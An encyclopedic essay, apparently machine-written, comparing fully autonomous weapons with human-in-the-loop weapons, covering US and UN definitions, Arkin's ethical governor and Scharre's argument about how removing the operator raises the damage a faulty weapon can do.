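# Whether fully autonomous weapons are safer and more humane than weapons with a human in the loop

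## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person switches it on, can choose and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. The simplest kind, the landmine, is old. Newer kinds include guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, loitering munitions (single-use flying weapons that circle an area until they find a target and dive into it) such as the Israeli Harpy, and drones whose onboard software recognises vehicles or people. The newest kinds are not yet in widespread use, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, though analysts have noted Russian use in Ukraine and American use in Iran. Outsiders often cannot tell how involved a person was in a particular strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

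Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons would make war less harmful. Some expect machines to make fewer mistakes than people, while others expect a person who has to approve each attack to catch the machine's mistakes. A fair comparison needs two weapons with the same sensors, software and warhead that differ only in whether a person must approve each attack. An autonomous drone doing better than a frightened soldier with a rifle would be weak evidence for removing human approval, because the same drone might also do better than the soldier with a person approving its attacks.

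### The steps of an attack

When a drone hunts tanks, the drone or its crew first finds something, perhaps a warm shape on a road. Someone or something has to identify the shape as a tank rather than a tractor, and as an enemy tank rather than a friendly one. The drone's camera then tracks it as it moves. The next step is selection, which means choosing this object, out of everything in view, as the one to attack. A person with authority approves the attack, the weapon fires, and afterwards someone assesses what it hit and whether to attack again.

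Who does what depends on the type of control.

| Step | Human in the loop (semi-autonomous) | Human on the loop (supervised autonomous) | Human out of the loop (fully autonomous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person or machine | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Track | Usually machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person, or machine proposes and person decides | Machine | Machine |
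| Approve | Person | Nobody; a person can veto | Nobody |
| Fire | Machine, on the person's order | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Person, with the machine's sensors | Person, who can halt further attacks | Machine, or a person afterwards |

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the three types to diplomats in his *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). A semi-autonomous machine stops and waits for a person to act before continuing. A supervised machine continues without waiting, but a person can intervene. A fully autonomous machine also continues without waiting, and nobody can intervene.

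The practical difference shows when the operator does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack if its operator falls asleep or the radio link drops before approval, whereas a supervised weapon goes ahead with the attack if its operator is asleep. Supervision also takes time. An operator who needs ten seconds to understand what the weapon is doing, but has only two, is out of the loop even if the weapon is officially classed as supervised.

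A person can be in the loop without steering the weapon all the way to impact. Militaries have long used "fire and forget" missiles and torpedoes, which nobody controls after release. These count as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target before launch. Some drones have terminal guidance, which is software that steers them over the last stretch to a target, often after the radio link is lost. If the operator chose the tank and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, a person is still in the loop.

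People still launch a fully autonomous weapon, write its instructions and set the rules it operates under, but they don't choose the particular target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports how the machine does this, as described by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. Sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares these with a stored target profile. If the match is good enough, it attacks. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

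### How governments define these weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator (2023 text, annotated in Scharre, 2023). The definition includes supervised weapons, whose operators can override them. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists certain fire-and-forget guided missiles as examples. US policy also requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, which is not the same as requiring a person to approve every shot.

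The United Nations characterisation is newer. A group of government experts drew it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who presented the report at a United Nations meeting the following week. But the talks ran past midnight, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates their end to the early hours of 5 September.

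In substance, the characterisation covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the group understood the test to be what a system can do, as recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. The group considered wording based on the purpose of a system's design, or on its primary function, but did not adopt it. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon by saying that it built the weapon mainly for something else.

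The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which is used to exclude some weapons from the characterisation. It means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A general class of targets, such as "tanks", does not qualify if the system selects which tanks to attack.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how it is used. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, described an older American example in a paper for CNAS (2021). The Army Tactical Missile System was to carry six small anti-armour munitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles, where each munition would search for, select and attack one vehicle. Because a person chooses the group, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the US definition. On the chair's reading, it would also seem to fall outside the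 UN characterisation, provided that the people firing the missile had a particular formation in mind. The same munitions would be autonomous if they were fired at a region where tanks might turn up.

The United States (2020) made a similar point to the other governments in the talks, using the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator identifies one tank and fires the missile at it, but an autonomous weapon if the operator sends the same missile to circle an area and find its own tank. It is less clear how the UN text would treat such a missile, because the text's test is what a weapon can do, while its exception depends on what the people attacking have decided.

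The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* recounts that the experts also argued for two years over whether the definition should include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". The choice matters because a weapon must do everything on the list to meet the definition, so a longer list excludes more weapons. For example, it is debatable whether a mine's pressure plate identifies anything, so including "identify" could exclude mines.

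The UN text is not binding. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed to it as a possible basis for international rules. In November 2026 they settled on two more years of work rather than treaty negotiations.

Some writers call on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous", so the same term can cover both a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it and one that waits for an order. When a source makes a claim about the safety of semi-autonomous weapons, it is worth checking which kind it means. France bans "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for its own forces but allows what it calls "partially autonomous" ones. In, on and out of the loop are not agreed legal categories. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the complaint that no one can agree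 on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Clever machines and simple ones

None of these definitions depends on how sophisticated the software is. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) states that the Pentagon's terms depend instead on whether the people who use a weapon can rely on it to select and engage targets. Scharre's CNAS presentation treats the relationship between person and machine, the machine's intelligence and the task it performs as three separate things. He compared a toaster with a mine. Both are very simple automatic devices, but people worry only about the mine.

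A landmine is therefore an out-of-the-loop weapon even though it has no software. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that anti-personnel mines count as autonomous weapons in one sense, because a victim's footstep is enough to set them off. A drone with the best image recognition available is still an in-the-loop weapon if it shows its operator a picture and waits for a decision. Better software may make either kind of weapon more accurate, but it does not change the type of control.

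### What a machine can do while a person still approves

Nearly every step of an attack can run automatically with a person still in the loop. By 2015, as Scharre told the diplomats, militaries already used machines to identify possible targets, track them, time the shot and home in on the target, and homing weapons had been in service for more than 70 years. Using AI only for navigation does not make a drone an autonomous weapon either. The deciding step is selecting the target, which the Lieber Institute treats as the core of the definition because it separates autonomous weapons from software that only advises a person.

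A guided bomb may kill fewer bystanders than an unguided one, but this isn't evidence for removing the human, because a weapon that waits for approval can have the same guidance. Evidence for removing the human has to show that the approval step itself does harm, for example by causing delay or by letting a tired or angry operator overrule the machine when it is right. The case for keeping the human depends on whether operators stop bad attacks more often than they stop good ones or add errors of their own.

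It is not always clear after a strike whether a person or the machine selected the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, operators had directed the drone towards the station, and software on board had then chosen a specific target, apparently propane tanks. The wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer and what looked like visual recognition software, but it cannot show on its own what the operators intended. If they had already chosen the station as their target, the software only refined the point of aim and a person was in the loop. If they had sent the drone there to look for something worth hitting, the machine selected the target.

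Militaries automate weapons for many reasons, among them greater precision and less work for the crew. Scharre gave three reasons for going further and removing the person from the choice of target:

- Speed. At least 30 countries had defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode in 2015, because rockets and missiles can arrive too quickly, and in too great a number, for people to approve each shot. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States named the Aegis system, which directs a warship's air defences, and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles.
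- Lost communications. Enemies jam radio links, and signals travel badly under water. A person can approve new targets over a link no faster than a 1990s dial-up modem, so the case for autonomy is strongest where there is no link at all and the targets move.
- Fear of rivals. A country may build autonomous weapons because it suspects that others will, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

The first two concern what the weapon can do in combat. The third would hold even if autonomous weapons were no better.

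### What "safer" and "more humane" mean

One weapon is safer than another if it causes fewer and smaller unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The term includes unacceptable collateral damage and fratricide, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

The harm from a weapon's failures depends on how often it fails and on its damage potential, which is the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects or stops it. A weapon that fails less often can therefore do more harm overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that one weapon goes wrong on 1 mission in 100, and its crew stops it after a single wrongful attack. Another goes wrong on only 1 mission in 1,000 but makes 50 wrongful attacks before anyone can intervene. Over 1,000 missions, the first should make about 10 wrongful attacks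 and the second about 50.

"More humane" means less suffering and fewer civilian deaths. A weapon can be safer without being more humane, because one that works exactly as its operators intend can still cause a great deal of suffering. An accident can also happen without harming civilians, for example if an autonomous torpedo sinks a friendly submarine.

Much also depends on whether one counts deaths per attack or deaths over a whole war. A country may be readier to fight if its weapons put fewer of its own soldiers at risk, and more civilians could then be harmed overall even if each attack harms fewer. In resolution 80/57 of December 2025, the UN General Assembly mentioned the possibility of a lower threshold for conflict, but also accepted that new technologies could, in certain circumstances, help to protect civilians better.

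For some writers, humane treatment also means respect for the people under attack. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, arguing that machines should not decide who lives or dies. Someone who holds that view could accept that a machine makes fewer errors and still object to its use. One can at least try to measure whether a weapon is "more humane" in the narrower sense, which leaves out respect.

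### The rules that apply to every attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Three of its rules come up throughout the debate.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. It matters most when identifying and selecting a target. This can be hard even with a good sensor, because fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected, and may look much like those still fighting.

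Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A lawful attack can therefore kill bystanders whom the attacker knew to be there. Somebody has to weigh the lives at risk against the military value of a target such as a bridge, and that value may change within the hour as the battle moves.

Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is what it seems to be, choosing a weapon and a time that put fewer people at risk, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can make a last check just before the attack. With a fully autonomous weapon, people must make their checks before launch and leave any later ones to the machine.

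The General Assembly's resolution restates that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with this law, but how much that rules out is disputed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that distinction limits when, where and how a military may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. On that view, whether a use is lawful depends as much on the place as on the weapon. A weapon that can recognise only the sound of a submarine might be lawful in deep water, but a military could not lawfully use one that recognises only the shape of a person in a crowded street.

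## The case that weapons without a human could spare more civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. His laboratory has also designed software for this purpose. His argument only requires robots to behave better in battle than people do, which he thinks is a low standard, and he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly.

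He compares a robot with a soldier, not with a weapon that waits for an operator's approval. Much of his argument would support that kind of weapon just as well.

### Soldiers under stress

Arkin traces many war crimes to soldiers who want revenge for lost friends, or who are frustrated, immature or badly trained. Long exposure to combat also wears soldiers down. He cites a study from the Second World War in which 98% of surviving troops had some kind of psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous fighting. He also lists causes that lie with commanders, such as unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would not want revenge, but a commander could still use it to kill as many people as possible.

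His most detailed evidence is a survey of American troops in Iraq. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, the Army Surgeon General's office set up the study at the request of the commanding general there, and the team carried it out between 28 August and 3 October 2006. It collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Arkin quotes these results, among others:

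| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for damaging private property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

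Well over a third of both groups thought troops should be allowed to use torture to save a comrade or to get important information. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning they had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone or damaged Iraqi property. Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* also reported that misconduct rose with stress.

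An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and she credited their leaders and training. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who admitted to mistreatment, unless she meant only torture.

The survey supports Arkin's claim that angry soldiers are more likely to mistreat people. It is weaker evidence about civilian deaths, because the figures he quotes do not include them. Troops kick people and smash furniture at close quarters, such as when searching a house, and an operator who approves strikes from a screen cannot do either.

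The survey Arkin uses as evidence also comes from a counterinsurgency, a kind of war in which he would not use autonomous weapons. Arkin (2015) would confine them to high-intensity wars between states, so that they seldom encounter civilians.

### What a robot might do better

A robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may die if he waits to find out who is driving. A robot could wait, or move closer to look, and its own side would lose at most a machine. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. It depends on commanders being willing to lose the machine, and an army short of robots might program them to defend themselves.

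Robots could also carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and could combine their readings with reports from elsewhere faster than a person can. They need not feel fear or anger. Arkin adds that they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect and ignore whatever contradicts it. He gives the example of the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Scenario fulfilment is believed to have been part of the cause.

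A robot working beside soldiers could also record what everyone does and report violations. Soldiers who knew this might behave better, which would matter a good deal if about half of them would not report a comrade. The United States (2019) similarly told other governments that new technology could make it easier to investigate and report possible violations.

These are all claims about what engineers could build, not measured error rates, and Arkin presents them as reasons to expect better performance in the future.

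### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of a program called the ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Arkin describes its two main tests in a chapter of UNODA (2017), an occasional paper from the UN's disarmament office. The attack must not break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions on when it may use force. There must also be an obligation to attack, which comes from a human commander.

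In more detail, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack. People must already have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor checks how certain the robot is of the target's identity. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can try to get a better look.
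3. The governor checks the prohibitions. Each one is a logical statement, such as "the robot has identified the target AND the target is close to a cultural landmark". If any of these statements is true, the governor refuses.
4. The governor checks the obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. At least one must apply, so the robot cannot attack merely because nothing forbids it.
5. The governor estimates collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon, tries different release positions, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one that does least harm. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
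6. If the governor finds an acceptable combination, it permits the attack. Otherwise it refuses, and it can tell the operator which rule was responsible.

The whole test fits into one line of symbols. Let λ be the robot's certainty about the target and τ the threshold. Let F be the set of prohibitions and O the set of obligations. Let D be the collateral damage from the best release position found for the weapon, and L(n) the most damage that the governor accepts for a target of military necessity n. The governor permits an attack only if

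λ ≥ τ, and every f in F is false, and at least one o in O is true, and D ≤ L(n).

The prototype uses a scale of necessity from 1 to 5. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The designers made these values up for the demonstration.

In one simulated test, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs came across an enemy convoy. There was a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The convoy was inside the zone where the drone was allowed to attack. No prohibition ruled out every attack on it, and an order to attack convoys obliged the drone to act. The designers had rated the targets in the area at level 2, so only low collateral damage was acceptable.

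The governor evaluated the bomb first and rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments. It permitted the attack after finding a position that spared both buildings, although anyone in the taxi might have died. In another test, it blocked the drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

The governor keeps civilian harm below a limit but does not necessarily choose the weapon that would harm the fewest civilians, because it moves to a weaker weapon only if the stronger one would do too much harm. In the designers' hypothetical figures, the bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and endangered noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile was only 20% effective but had a danger radius of 20 feet, so it might have spared the taxi. Once the governor had found an acceptable way to drop the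 bomb, it would not have gone on to evaluate the missile.

The tests also assumed that the drone had already identified the convoy, the buildings and the taxi correctly. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) points out that a governor does not help a machine recognise objects in a cluttered scene. He also objects that it treats ethics as a set of clear rules, with an equally clear way of settling conflicts between them. To judge whether civilian harm is excessive, a machine would have to understand what destroying the target would achieve and how the enemy might respond.

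Arkin argues that a robot does not need all of a person's moral faculties to obey the laws of war in narrow circumstances. This seems plausible for a rule against bombing a hospital whose position is known, but less convincing for deciding how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a convoy, a judgment the designers made in advance by choosing a number.

### The American list of benefits

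At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States submitted a working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), urging other governments to encourage innovation in these technologies rather than try to stigmatise or ban it. The full title refers to technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons, a broader category than the weapons themselves. Most of the paper's examples would work just as well with a person approving every attack.

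| Example | How it could protect civilians | Does it require removing human approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and ammunition that destroy or disarm themselves | They are less likely to hit someone by accident | No |
| AI that searches surveillance video | Commanders learn where civilians are | No |
| Software that predicts a weapon's effects | Planners can choose a safer weapon, aim point or angle | No |
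| Guided bombs and missiles | Fewer weapons or smaller warheads do the same job | No; a person can choose the target |
| Gun mounts with programmed no-fire zones | The gun does not fire into protected areas | No |
| Cluster bombs whose submunitions find and attack individual vehicles | The submunitions do not scatter unguided over an area | Only if no person has chosen the particular group of vehicles |
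| Scout robots and detectors that locate enemy fire | Troops have more time and are less likely to shoot at the wrong place | No |
| Guns that shoot down rockets, shells and mortar rounds | Commanders gain time for a considered response | Often, because there is too little time to approve each shot |

Guided bombs are the clearest evidence of a humanitarian benefit. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Using fewer bombs reduces the chance of hitting something else. But people chose the bridge as the target, so this benefit did not require weapons that select their own targets.

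Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds provide the best case for letting weapons fire without human approval. But these guns can run under human supervision, and their targets are projectiles, so we can learn little from their benefits about whether a machine should choose which people to attack.

One of the paper's examples even uses human intervention as a safeguard. The paper quotes Pentagon policy, under which a weapon that cannot complete an attack in the intended time should stop or "seek additional human operator input".

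### Whether the machine should have the final say

Most of the benefits Arkin describes are also possible with an operator in the loop. A robot can hold fire because nobody is aboard, and this is still true when its operator is safe in another country. The operator might still want to shoot quickly to protect friendly troops nearby, but the same urgency would apply to an autonomous weapon ordered to protect them. Either kind of weapon can carry better sensors, and a robot can record violations without being armed.

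The ability to combine information quickly is a partial exception. Software can do this and show the operator the result, but the operator then needs time to understand it. The delay matters if an attack has to happen within seconds, and the operator cannot approve it at all if the enemy has jammed the link to the weapon.

Autonomous weapons feel no anger or fear, and of their benefits, this could be the most direct argument against having an operator. Arkin notes that abuses of Predator and Reaper drones have occurred with a human operator directly in charge. He also worries that distance encourages "numbed killing", because a remote operator can pretend that the targets are not people. If so, keeping operators at a safe distance removes their fear but can numb them to killing.

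An ethical governor could restrain an operator as well as a robot, though. Suppose a weapon fires only if the governor permits the attack and the operator approves it. An angry operator might approve an unlawful attack, but the governor would block it if it detected the violation, just as it would without an operator. The operator might also refuse an attack that the governor had wrongly permitted.

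Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the governor wrongly permits 20 of every 1,000 attacks the weapon proposes. An operator who catches five of them leaves 15, while one who approves everything leaves all 20. As long as the proposed attacks and the governor stay the same, an operator who can only refuse attacks cannot increase the number of wrongful ones.

Human approval could still lead to civilian deaths in other ways. A gun that waits for approval may fire too late to stop a rocket from hitting a town. Civilians may walk into the target area while the operator is deciding, and the weapon may not check again. Designers might accept a less reliable governor because they expect the operator to catch its mistakes. And if an operator can overrule the governor when it blocks an attack, anger and prejudice could again influence the decision. Arkin's evidence about soldiers in Iraq is relevant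 to this last danger, but it does not establish the others.

Arkin doesn't consistently argue for removing people. In 2015 he wanted designers to include "runtime human overrides", as in a supervised weapon, and robots to fight alongside soldiers without replacing them. Sparrow considers a weapon that relies on human supervision to attack in complex environments "at most semi-autonomous", and observes that it loses much of its advantage in speed and in working without a radio link. Arkin also welcomed the idea of ethical advisory systems for human fighters, which would offer some of the governor's benefits while leaving the decision to a person.

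He goes further in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, saying there may be a moral imperative to use autonomous weapons if they prove better at sparing civilians. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that militaries have a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities. But a person usually chooses the targets of these munitions, as at the Thanh Hoa bridge.

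### Tonkens's criticism and Arkin's replies

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens is sympathetic to Arkin's motives and agrees that anyone who builds such machines ought to program them to behave ethically. But he doubts the rest of the argument, because it is unclear whether machines could behave more ethically than people. He also argues that people will keep committing wrongs as long as they also take part in wars, especially when automated warfare confronts them with new and complicated ethical problems.

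Tonkens also argues that a robot might behave better than a soldier in certain situations, yet a war with robots might be no more ethical overall than one without them. Even if lethal robots would prevent some human wrongdoing, they are not necessarily the best way to prevent it.

Arkin wrote in 2013 that he thought autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war better than humans in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems he listed included telling targets apart on the battlefield and recognising people who are out of the fight, for instance because they are wounded. However, he sees no fundamental scientific barrier and thinks a ban before the research is finished would be premature.

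He would answer the point about continuing human wrongs by saying that robots can watch the soldiers beside them. This reply has merit, but it supports using machines as witnesses rather than letting them choose targets.

Arkin acknowledges that such weapons might make it easier to start wars, and might spread to other countries or to missions they were not designed for. He says he has good answers to these concerns and gives them elsewhere, chiefly in his 2009 book. But his main argument is a comparison of how robots and soldiers behave once a war has begun, so it cannot settle whether robots would reduce the total harm from war.

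Arkin argues that war crimes have persisted despite laws and better training, and calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". But the survey gives some reason to think that training and leadership could still achieve more. A third of Marines and over a quarter of soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. Congress responded by asking the Department of Defense for strategies to improve training in battlefield ethics. Answering Tonkens's objection would require comparing robots with measures like these, and with machines that only advise or record.

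### From simulation to physical robots

In 2013 Arkin described the governor for lethal force as a proof of concept that his laboratory had tested in simulation, and called it "baby-steps". The US Army's research office had helped fund the work. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in a project, so he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design.

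His 2017 review in UNODA mentions no test of the lethal version on a real weapon, but it does describe related systems for other purposes:

- Arkin's group adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that would step in when relations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver start to break down. Its rules come from occupational therapy manuals.
- Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School developed ethical constraints for unmanned undersea vehicles, and tested whether a vehicle could complete a search without entering forbidden areas.
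- Researchers in Britain worked on formally verifying that the software of an unmanned civilian aircraft selects the most ethical plan available, for example when it runs low on fuel.
- A group in Bristol added a layer of ethical rules to a robot's ordinary controller. The layer predicts the consequences of possible actions and can suggest better ones. The group tested it on two small humanoid robots.

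The Bristol experiment shows that a program of this general kind can run on a physical robot. It is much weaker evidence that such a program could protect civilians in battle, where an enemy would try to deceive the sensors and a mistake could kill someone. Arkin himself estimated in 2017 that battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037.

In a newspaper article, *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) favours a moratorium on the use of autonomous weapons until research has demonstrated a humanitarian benefit. He wrote that governments should ban the technology if it cannot reduce harm to civilians.

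## The case for keeping a human in the loop

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) compares two weapons of similar quality, only one of which waits for a person to approve each attack, rather than comparing robots with soldiers as Arkin does. He argues that removing the person makes a weapon more dangerous even if it then makes fewer mistakes, because a single fault can do far more damage before anyone corrects it.

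He leaves law and ethics aside and assumes that the autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions. He doesn't assume that people are reliable. Operators make mistakes, and some soldiers commit atrocities.

He uses "risk" to mean both the probability of a failure and its consequences. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. Better software makes failures less likely, but removing the operator makes their consequences worse.

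### What determines the damage

Scharre says that a weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do before a person stops it, depends on:

- Hazard. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars.
- Delay before correction. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can see what one attack did before approving the next. A supervised weapon keeps attacking until its operator notices the fault, understands it and intervenes. Nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon during its mission.
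- Firing rate. A faster weapon makes more wrongful attacks during the same delay.
- Ammunition. A weapon has to stop when it runs out.
- Reach. A weapon that covers more ground, or stays out for longer, is likelier to come across something it will mistake for a target.
- Number of identical copies. If one weapon has a software flaw, the others of its type probably have it too.

Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one shows how these combine. Let h be the harm from one wrongful attack, r the number of attacks per hour, t the hours before somebody stops the weapon, m the number of missiles it carries, and n the number of copies with the same fault. Then

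damage potential ≈ h × n × (r × t or m, whichever is smaller).

Reach sets a further limit, because a weapon cannot attack more wrong targets than it can find.

A hypothetical drone carries four missiles and can fire one every ten minutes. If a fault makes it attack the wrong targets, a supervisor who stops it after ten minutes limits it to about one wrongful attack, but without a supervisor it could make four. If 200 drones have the same fault, supervisors would limit the total to about 200 wrongful attacks, when it could otherwise reach 800.

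Scharre says a supervisor who cannot react in time is like an inattentive passenger with a steering wheel in a self-driving car travelling at motorway speed in dense traffic. He calls this "merely the illusion of control".

### Four weapons with the same faulty seeker

Scharre illustrates the argument with four weapons that attack enemy radars. The HARM, a fast missile that homes in on a radar's signals, and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, are real. The other two are imaginary versions of a reusable drone, one of which needs human approval before each attack.

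| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | How long it can search | Wrongful attacks before anyone can correct the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile (semi-autonomous) | A person, before launch | About four and a half minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy (fully autonomous) | The machine, within an area that people chose | More than two and a half hours | One per launch, including any Harpys already in the air |
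| Radar-hunting drone with approval (semi-autonomous) | A person, after the drone finds it | As long as the same drone without approval | One per approval |
| Radar-hunting drone without approval (fully autonomous) | The machine | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Suppose all four have the same seeker, the part that detects and homes in on targets, and a fault makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

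A HARM can hit the wrong target only if that target is in the seeker's view during a short flight towards a place its crew chose. If one does, the crew can stop firing HARMs. A Harpy is more likely to attack the wrong target because it flies for more than 30 times as long over a much wider area. Its crew can also stop launching, but may not be able to recall the Harpys already searching.

The drone that needs approval to attack also covers a wide area. When it identifies a target as a radar, it sends the details to its operator, perhaps with a picture of the target and its surroundings, which needs little bandwidth. If the identification is wrong, the operator might notice and refuse. If the operator misses the error, one missile is lost to the wrong target, and the operator can then halt further attacks. If the same drone didn't need approval, it could keep attacking wrong targets until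 it ran out of missiles, potentially over thousands of miles.

The two drones make the fairest comparison because they differ only in the approval step, whereas the HARM and the Harpy also differ in how long they fly. Each Harpy can make only one wrongful attack, even though it is fully autonomous. Designers can therefore reduce potential damage by limiting ammunition or range, as well as by keeping an operator.

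A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands near homes, while a Harpy crew can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars across the whole area. If a drone can return to base, a military might also send it on patrol during a crisis. If the drone needed no approval to attack, it could start a war that no person had decided to start.

A drone that needs an operator's approval to strike is safer than a fully autonomous one only if the operator can recognise the drone's mistakes. Scharre assumes that operators have enough information to make a real decision and do not approve strikes without thinking. An operator who saw only the words "enemy radar" on a screen could not tell that the seeker had misidentified the target.

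### Why testing cannot remove every fault

Scharre uses normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, to argue that engineers can't be relied on to find every fault before anyone uses the weapon. The theory holds that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads so quickly that people have little time to respond.

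Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979:

1. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed. A repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators.
3. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. Its core was still hot, so pressure rose.
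4. A valve opened to release the pressure and then stuck open. Its warning light failed as well, and a third of the water around the core escaped.

All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was simple enough to prevent, but nobody had expected them to combine.

Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can sometimes reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless. NASA removed every known error from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and removing the errors took teams of engineers a great deal of work.

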